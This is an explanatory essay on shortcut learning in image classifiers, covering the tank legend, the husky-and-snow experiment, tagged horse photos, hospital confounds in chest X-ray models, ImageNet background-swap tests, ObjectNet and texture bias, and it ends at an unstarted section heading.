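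None of these people identifies the researchers or a report of their work. Writers who cite a source cite another retelling, often one by Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research. The 1992 article called the story a "legend", but Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

In some versions, the network already fails on photographs held back from the original collection, which is a sign of overfitting rather than a shortcut.

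The tank story most likely began with a remark by Edward Fredkin, an American computer scientist. In a 2013 email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The speaker described training a network to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't mention in the email whether anyone checked if he was right.

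*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who developed a layered network at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to find tanks in aerial photographs, but this link is a guess. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody publicly contradicted the rumour.

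The way the project prepared its images also makes Fredkin's explanation unlikely, if this was the work he heard about. A 1962 report describes the use of a Laplacian, an operation that compares the brightness of each point with that of its neighbours. In its simplest form, for a point with brightness $p$ and four neighbours, it calculates

$$4p-(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4)$$

If better weather adds the same amount $c$ to all five values, the result changes by $4c-4c=0$, so a uniform change in brightness is removed before the network receives the image. Sharp shadows would remain because they have edges, but the photographs appear to have had similar lighting.

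The story is still useful as an invented example of a shortcut, but it can't show that an army network ever failed this way or how common such failures are. According to the essay, average brightness is an unlikely shortcut for a modern network, because developers usually standardise brightness and often vary it at random during training. It also argues that failures of this general kind are not particularly common or serious in practice.

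Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, to distinguish scores of chorales by Bach from those by music students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that a lower corner contained a single whole note in one set and usually four quarter notes in the other. His friend checked and confirmed that the machine was using this difference.

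The other account is by Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose project aimed to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day, so a classifier could use them to identify the class. The classifier did surprisingly well until a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographs held back for testing from the same sessions would have contained the same bubbles. Dietterich concluded that researchers should always randomise the order of such work, even if they do not know what might otherwise go wrong.

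### The husky and the wolf

Another popular story is about a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but learned to detect snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the faulty classifier on purpose to find out whether people would notice, though people often tell the story as an accident.

For "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer of an existing image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

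With such a small, hand-picked training set, the classifier had little chance of learning anything else. Early layers of a network also respond mostly to local colours and textures, so snow is much easier to detect than the differences between two similar animals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a normally trained network would rely on snow.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing which patches of each photograph had influenced the classifier's answer.

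| Students, out of 27 | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

Both counterexamples were among the ten photographs, yet fewer than half of these trained students mentioned snow at first. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They don't describe a comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time.

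The same paper does report an accidental case, although with text instead of images. A classifier trained to sort messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism was correct for 94.0% of held-back messages, but for only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects. It relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. After the researchers removed many such words from the training data, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-back messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who tested only on held-back messages would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

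### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

Researchers often call a model that relies on unintended cues a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that became a sensation around 1900 because he could supposedly count. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading subtle facial expressions of the people who asked the questions, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

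*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an accidental case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The paper examines a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics about small patches of an image. Both did very well on the test set. For certain horse pictures, heat maps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source.

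To confirm this, the researchers edited the images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled "car", its answer changed to "horse". The edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because the two versions of each picture differ only in the tag.

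According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automated search of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the tags for many years. The test images had the same tags, so the classifier passed the usual test.

Unlike the snow in the wolf pictures, the tag appeared in only about a fifth of the horse pictures, so the classifier needed other cues as well. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heat maps and found that it sometimes used the horse and rider, and sometimes wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. A single accuracy figure for horses does not distinguish between these strategies.

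The neural network had learned to treat plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of rectangular photographs, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the problem when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only through the clustering. Searching the original photographs would not have revealed it, because their own processing had added the padding.

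### Cows on beaches and animals at new camera locations

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018). They ran three photographs through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, and listed the five most confident tags for each. For a cow on a pasture, the tags included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, they included "water" and "beach" but no animal. Another seaside picture got "mammal" but not "cow". Three selected photographs can't show how often the service made such mistakes or what its training pictures contained.

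The main experiment in the paper measured a similar problem on a much larger scale. Biologists use camera traps, which take pictures when they detect heat or motion, to monitor wild animals. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures taken on even days at ten of the locations and tested it on pictures taken there on odd days. They also tested it at nine new locations. The table gives the percentage of pictures with an animal that the network labelled incorrectly:

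| What the network received | Same locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Only the area around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The column for the same locations shows the usual test, in which the backgrounds had already appeared in the training images. The error rate more than doubled at new locations. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the difference.

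Both mechanisms behind spurious distinctions could have contributed. Each location had its own mix of species, so the background gave some information about the label. The training data also lacked examples of the same species against the new backgrounds.

It is less clear how much of the difference was due to the background itself. Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and reduced the gap from about 22 percentage points to 11. But the error rate for cropped pictures was 2.4 times as high at the new locations as at the familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times for whole pictures. The crops still contained some background, and the locations also differed in other ways, such as whether the camera used infrared light or a white flash.

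Finding an animal was less sensitive to location than naming its species. On a common measure of detection that runs from 0 to 100, two detectors scored about 77 at familiar locations and about 71 at new ones. Cameras often took several pictures in a row, and when the researchers counted only the most confident detection in each sequence, both detectors scored about 85 at familiar and new locations.

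More training data helped, but Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to perform as well at new locations as it did at familiar ones with 500. The estimate is rough because it comes from lines that fit the individual results only loosely.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

The background of a medical image can include signs of where it was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

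They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The combined score was high partly because knowing the hospital is already very useful. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. About 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.9% of those without it came from NIH. The model ranks a pair correctly if the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both come from the same hospital, their scores are tied, which counts as half:

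$$0.915\times0.799+\tfrac12\,(0.915\times0.201+0.085\times0.799)\approx0.86$$

Zech and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.861 for such a model on the actual test images. This advantage disappears within a single hospital. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained only on Mount Sinai or only on NIH images. Combining the data therefore greatly improved the overall score without making the network much better at recognising pneumonia at either hospital.

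Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the test images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

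To test whether networks exploit this information, the researchers put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
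| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training images, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals. Its performance on images from Indiana did not improve and may have become worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. For the training set with the strongest link between hospital and disease, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the interval for the balanced set.

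*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that large collections from many sources make shortcuts less likely. But the pneumonia results show that combining two sources creates a new shortcut if the disease is much more common in one of them.

Using data from only one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues looked through the images and found that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

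Medical treatment can also leave clues in an image. Zech and colleagues warn that a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, may learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it. Such a model could do well at many hospitals but still miss patients not yet treated, who most need a diagnosis.

Relying on a clue of this kind is not always clearly a fault. News coverage of a skin cancer classifier reported that it was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that the ruler could remain a useful sign as long as dermatologists keep measuring such growths. The ruler would be misleading in photographs that patients take at home.

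### COVID-19 models and shortcuts that also work elsewhere

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Several took their positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this nearly the worst possible case, because any systematic difference between the sources then correlates perfectly with the label. A training set with every 1 in one typeface and every 7 in another would have a similar problem.

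They reproduced the approach with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The models did well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other images, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published them.

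Images in scientific publications may show clearer signs of COVID-19 than those of other patients who test positive, which could explain part of the drop. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained. Simpler models did no better.

Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows added for publication. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The kind of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used the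 patient's position as well.

The models may also have learned some genuine signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. The network made the lungs more opaque, which is consistent with the disease, but it also changed the markers and borders.

Testing at another hospital may not reveal every shortcut. Positive and negative images differed in patient position in both the original data and the Spanish data, so a model could exploit this difference in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model can gain accuracy from this without detecting any sign of illness. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They inferred this from the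 loss of half the performance at other hospitals and from evidence that shortcuts contributed to the rest, but did not measure the share directly.

### X-ray models from 2023 to 2025

How researchers collect the images makes a difference. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested several collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but sharpness and contrast are only two of the many ways X-rays can differ.

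A model's performance can also differ between sets of images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays collected between February 2020 and February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from that collection but 0.67 on another set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. The model may have learned a shortcut, but the patients and the disease may also have changed over that time.

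In March 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of X-ray models suitable for clinical use. Its evidence for that lack is a review conducted a year after the start of the pandemic, which does not cover newer models. The paper presents free tools that check and standardise large collections of chest X-rays before training. The tools give developers statistics about the collection and suggest which images a person should examine.

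## Experiments that change the background and keep the object, 2007 to 2025

The camera-trap and X-ray studies compared whole collections of images, which differed in more than their backgrounds. An intervention isolates the cause better because the researcher changes only one thing in an image and gives both versions to the same model. Any difference between the two answers must come from that change. Swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays was a small intervention.

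An experiment that changes only the background must keep the object's pixels, position and size the same. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) accepts two pictures as a pair only if the same cut-out object appears in the same place in both. One pair can still mislead, since the new background may contain something that itself influences the model's output. The paper therefore repeats the comparison with a neutral background and checks whether the two results agree.

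According to *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), Jianguo Zhang and colleagues found in 2007 that a recogniser depended on the backgrounds in the PASCAL photographs, the series later found to contain the tagged horses. The recogniser was a "bag of features" model, which describes a picture by the kinds of small patches it contains and ignores their arrangement. It worked better on new pictures after training on varied backgrounds.

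### The nine-class ImageNet test

Xiao and colleagues wanted to measure the same dependence in modern networks trained on ImageNet. They merged several hundred ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their test set has 450 photographs per class, or 4,050 in all.

ImageNet includes a rectangle marking the object for some of its photographs. The researchers kept photographs with exactly one rectangle and used a program called GrabCut to cut the object out along its outline. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded cut-outs that missed the object or included a lot of background. To make pictures without the object, they blacked it out or covered it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They decided against software that fills the gap with plausible content, because it might, for example, fill a hole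 in a flower with an insect.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after three kinds of training. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Test pictures | Trained on the large set of photographs | Trained on the small set of photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.32% | 85.95% | 73.23% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.90% | 73.80% | 71.33% |
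| Object on a background from a random class | 75.60% | 53.58% | 71.53% |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.21% | 48.77% | 71.09% |
| Object on black | 84.12% | 63.23% | 74.89% |
| Background with a black silhouette of the object | 55.78% | 42.22% | 26.72% |
| Background with a strip copied over the object | 43.60% | 40.54% | 14.62% |
| Background with a black rectangle over the object | 34.02% | 32.94% | 15.33% |

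The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random ones. For the network in the first column it is

$$89.90-75.60=14.30\ \text{percentage points}$$

which means about 3,641 correct answers out of 4,050 in one case and 3,062 in the other.

The subtraction starts from accuracy on same-class backgrounds because pasting itself affects accuracy. Accuracy is 20.72 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, but it is already 6.42 points lower when the new background comes from the same class. Both pasted versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, so the subtraction should largely cancel their effects.

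The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If the random draw can include the object's own class, about one picture in nine has a suitable background by chance. Without those pictures, accuracy would be roughly 73.8% and the gap about 16 points.

The bottom rows of the table show that networks can identify the class from the background alone far more often than chance. Part of this may come from the size of the covered area, which reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects on black still scored about 23% on the pictures without objects.

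Xiao and colleagues also report that the network trained on the small set "required" the background for about 35% of the test pictures, meaning that it got the original right but failed on a random background. This count includes failures caused by the pasting, and moving objects to same-class backgrounds alone lowered this network's accuracy by 12 points, so the background gap is the more careful measure.

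### The most harmful background

Random backgrounds show the average effect, so to find the worst case, the researchers tried many backgrounds for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background led the model to predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% is the share of objects for which a harmful background exists, not an error rate. A long search can find such a background even if they are rare. If each background had only a 1% chance of misleading the model, independently of the others, trying 207 backgrounds per object would be enough to reach 87.5%. The figure matters most where someone can choose the background to deceive the model.

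### Why better models used backgrounds more and depended on them less

Xiao and colleagues compared five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The least accurate, a small network for mobile phones, scored 67.9% on ImageNet, and the most accurate scored 80.0%. The most accurate network scored slightly higher than the least accurate on backgrounds without objects (20.6% versus 15.7%) and much higher on objects with random backgrounds (77.6% versus 56.1%). It also had a smaller background gap, 7.8 points compared with 13.6.

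A network can improve in both ways at once because it weighs the background against the object. Suppose a weak network gets two points of evidence for "fish" from the object and three for "insect" from the background, so it outputs "insect". A better network might get six points from the fish and four from the background. It would identify the background alone more reliably, but would output "fish" when the fish is present.

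The trend is loose, since the ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five, 6.0 points, although two of the others were more accurate on ImageNet. The same architecture had a gap of 14.3 points when trained on only the nine classes, and the researchers could not fully explain why training on all of ImageNet helped so much. Training with 144 finer classes instead of nine, which might force a network to rely on the object, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more data for the nine classes hardly changed it.

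Newer networks do better on these pictures. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report results for DINOv2, a model first trained on images without labels. Its large version scored 98.3% on the original photographs, 95.5% with same-class backgrounds and 90.2% with random ones, 5.3 points lower than with same-class backgrounds. Even a ResNet-50 in their comparison reached 84.6% with random backgrounds, against 76.3% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in 2020.

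The result still depends heavily on training. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested three image encoders of equal size that had learned from pictures and captions. Each encoder turned images into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on the original photographs used those numbers to classify images.

| Method of training the encoder | Drop, same-class background | Drop, random background | Background gap |
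|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

*LeVLJEPA* stresses that its method has the smallest drops from the original photographs, but SigLIP does slightly better on the background gap, calculated here from those drops. The differences are so small that the ranking depends on whether the measure includes the effect of pasting.

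Another recent experiment covers the object instead of moving it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examines which class a network assigns to each region of an image. In about 90% of ordinary photographs, two networks based on vision transformers assigned the object's class to some part of the background. The object itself can cause this, because a transformer passes information between all regions. Covering the object lowered the rate to 35.8% for one network and 37.9% for the other. The object was therefore responsible for much of the original rate, though the background still suggested the right class in over a third of the pictures.

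### ObjectNet and photographs taken to order

Real photographs avoid the problems of pasting, but nobody can reshoot all of ImageNet with different backgrounds. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each person an object, one of four kinds of room to put it in, a way to turn it, and one of three angles to photograph it from. After checking 95,824 photographs from 5,982 people, the researchers kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object.

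Random assignment breaks the link between object and surroundings, so that a plate, for example, is as likely to be in a bedroom as in a kitchen. Unlike a pasted pair, this control does not require photographs of the same object before and after a change. The control is incomplete because the researchers removed almost half of the photographs and some objects were hard to place in certain positions.

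Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same kinds of object in ImageNet. ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people were right about 95% of the time.

The background's share of this loss is harder to determine. For each kind of object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms by the network's accuracy, then averaged the results over all objects. The gap between the best and worst rooms was about 15 points, compared with 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle.

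Ranking the rooms separately for each object and then averaging exaggerates the differences between them. There were about 160 photographs of each kind of object, or 40 per room. If a network had the same 29% chance of being right in each room, luck alone would put the best of the four rooms about 15 points ahead of the worst. With a 5% chance, the gap would be about seven points. Much of the 15-point difference between rooms could therefore be sampling noise. The overall drop on ObjectNet is real, but this breakdown is weak evidence that the background caused a particular share of it.

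*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) cropped the photographs to the object. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points when the paper ran its own code on both the cropped and uncropped photographs. The networks still scored well below their ImageNet results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also found a solid improvement from cropping. But cropping also makes the object larger in the network's input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

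By 2025, the large drop had mostly disappeared for the strongest image encoders. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives results for five of them, which classified the pictures from written class names without training on either collection's labels. They scored between 73.0% and 82.2% on ObjectNet and between 80.4% and 84.3% on ImageNet. Each encoder's two scores differed by 1.6 to 7.4 points. This difference is only roughly comparable with the original drop of 40 to 45 points, which was measured on just the kinds of object that the two collections share.

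The standard ObjectNet test also uses only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 kinds of object that have a counterpart in ImageNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) points out that testing on this reduced set rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes, so it adds a test with all 313.

### Texture against shape

Experiments can also change an object's surface and keep its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to find out what convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on. Other work had shown that networks could still classify pictures after scrambling had destroyed the overall shape, although researchers had often assumed that such networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

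The team began with 160 photographs of objects on white and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. All four networks in the study classified every one of these pictures correctly. A program for style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, then combined them into 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape share is

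$$\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

Answers that matched neither don't count. There were many, because some pictures were hard for both people and networks. Ten people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Shape share |
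|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers made Stylized-ImageNet to find out whether the networks' preference for texture came from their design or their training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%. Since its design had not changed, the training data must have caused most of the original preference.

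Another test confirmed that texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of an object, included the right label in its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures instead, the figure was 10.0%.

Texture is part of the object, so using it is easier to defend than using the background. A zebra's stripes, for example, are good evidence of a zebra. But Geirhos and colleagues found that relying on shape has practical advantages, since the network trained on repainted pictures handled most kinds of noise and distortion better. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then adjusted on ordinary ones reached 76.7%, so relying more on shape need not reduce accuracy.

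### Small objects in the corner

In most of these experiments the object was large and close to the centre, as it usually is in ImageNet. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the effect of changing the object's size and position. They cut out the rectangle around each object and used software to fill the hole. Then they pasted the rectangle back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own filled-in background or one from another picture.

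The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks in their main comparison. It scored 85.86% on the unedited photographs.

| Share of the picture that the object fills | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.82% | 76.54% | 67.43% | 60.92% |
| 9/64 | 74.42% | 70.05% | 50.81% | 46.47% |
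| 1/16 | 59.62% | 50.14% | 20.15% | 14.98% |

Shrinking the object removes detail, so accuracy falls even on the object's own background. The effect of the background is the difference within a row. For objects in the centre, another background lowers accuracy by 12.4 points at the largest size, 23.6 at the middle size and 39.5 at the smallest. This gap therefore depends heavily on how large the objects are in the test pictures, which a single figure for a network does not show.

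A harder version used backgrounds that strongly suggest a particular label. The researchers took backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base often recognised even without the object, such as volleyball and gondola. They then pasted in objects from ten other classes, nearly all of them dogs. When the pasted object was at its largest and in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 83.2% on the objects' own backgrounds to 45.4%. When the object was at its smallest and in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy was 1.0%, and the other four networks got none right.

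Some of those errors are arguable, because a filled-in volleyball picture may still show a net and players, and "volleyball" then fairly describes most of the image, even with a tiny dog in the corner. The errors at the largest size are clearer, because the dog's rectangle fills a quarter of the picture and is in the middle.

The study also found an exception to the finding that more accurate networks are more robust. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained on randomly altered and mixed pictures. This training raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.13% to 80.33%. But when the largest objects were placed in the corner of another background, its accuracy was 36.40%, compared with 46.57% for the other version. Fine-tuning on the edited pictures helped much more, and retraining only the last layer gave about the same average result.

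### Whether pasted pictures are a fair test

Almost all of this evidence comes from edited or synthetic images. A pasted object may have a visible edge, the wrong lighting or an impossible size for its surroundings. A network might fail because of these faults, and we would then learn little from its errors about how it handles an unedited photograph of a cow on a beach.

The same-class backgrounds in the nine-class test partly address this objection, since those pictures have pasted edges too. But the edges may be less visible on same-class backgrounds. A fish cut out of one stretch of water probably leaves a fainter outline on other water than on a lawn. If so, some of the background gap comes from the edges, and the subtraction does not remove their effect.

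Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked the effect of pasting more directly. Before changing any backgrounds, Li pasted each of 800 objects back onto its own surroundings and excluded any network whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. On the first set of photographs, 18 of the 20 networks passed, and on a new set 14 did, so pasting by itself had little overall effect on most of them. The check counts only the net change, so new errors and new successes could cancel out. It may also miss effects of pasting onto other backgrounds, where the object's edge can be more visible.

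The background still mattered for the networks that passed. Li had used 20 other networks to find the hardest way to assign eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object, such as aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, the 14 networks averaged 50.3% with a random assignment and 43.7% with the hardest one. Both tests contained the same objects and backgrounds in different combinations.

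How the object is cut out can considerably change the measured effect of the background. Fatima and colleagues repeated their tests with objects cut along their outlines instead of in rectangles. For ConvNeXt-Base and the largest objects in the centre, another background then lowered accuracy by 24.9 points instead of 12.4. They attribute the generally lower accuracy with outlines to poor cut-outs of small, thin objects such as insects. The rectangles may also have made the test easier by keeping a margin of the original background around the object.

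Tests with pasted pictures therefore give good evidence that a network uses the background, and they can show which backgrounds harm recognition most. They are less reliable for predicting how many errors the network will make in use. That prediction requires real photographs, such as those from new camera-trap locations.

### Whether the background is legitimate evidence

These experiments measure how much a recogniser relies on the background, but they don't settle whether that reliance is a fault. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people also use context, citing work by Antonio Torralba from 2003, and that context may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. On this view, a recogniser that ignores the sea behind a small grey shape throws away useful information. The opposing view is that a recogniser should still work when the usual background is absent, because moving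 an object doesn't change what it is. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to test this ability.

The nine-class table offers some support for using context. The network trained on random backgrounds had almost no background gap, but it scored only 73.23% on original photographs, 12.7 points below the network trained on the same number of ordinary ones. Which of the two is better depends on how often the background will fit the object in use. If a share $q$ of the pictures has a same-class background and the rest a random one, the two networks are equally accurate when

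$$73.80\,q+53.58\,(1-q)=71.33\,q+71.53\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q\approx0.88$. The network that uses backgrounds is better only if they fit in more than 88% of cases. If the fitting cases are original photographs instead of pasted ones, the threshold falls to about 59%.

Ignoring the background may also reduce accuracy less than the table suggests. The objects contain nearly all the necessary information. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on objects on a black background scored 84.20%, close to the 85.95% of the network trained and tested on whole photographs. Aniraj and colleagues built a system that uses the whole picture to find the object, then classifies it using only the regions it has selected. The system scored 97.5% on the original photographs and 91.1% with random backgrounds, while DINOv2 at the same size scored 98.1% and 87.1%. Context still plays a role, though a more limited one,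 because the background influences which regions the system selects.

Comparing a background with a plain one shows whether it helps or only does harm. For the network trained on the large nine-class set, a same-class background raised accuracy by 5.8 points over plain black, and a random one lowered it by 8.5. Li found almost no benefit, with none of the 64 combinations of object and background beating plain grey by more than 1.3 points when averaged over 20 networks. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 5.5 points against the sky and 51.3 against buildings, while accuracy on dogs hardly changed with any background. Li's backgrounds were patches of a single material, such as grass or sky, and may have contained fewer clues than whole scenes.

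The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different pictures. When an object is tiny or blurred, its surroundings may be the best evidence available, and a person would use them too. But it is still a fault if a network fails to recognise more than half of the dogs shown in the centre of a picture because there is a volleyball court behind them. Tests that vary the size of the object can distinguish these cases, which a single average over all pictures combines.

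## Training a model to ignore a known variation, 2019 to 2026

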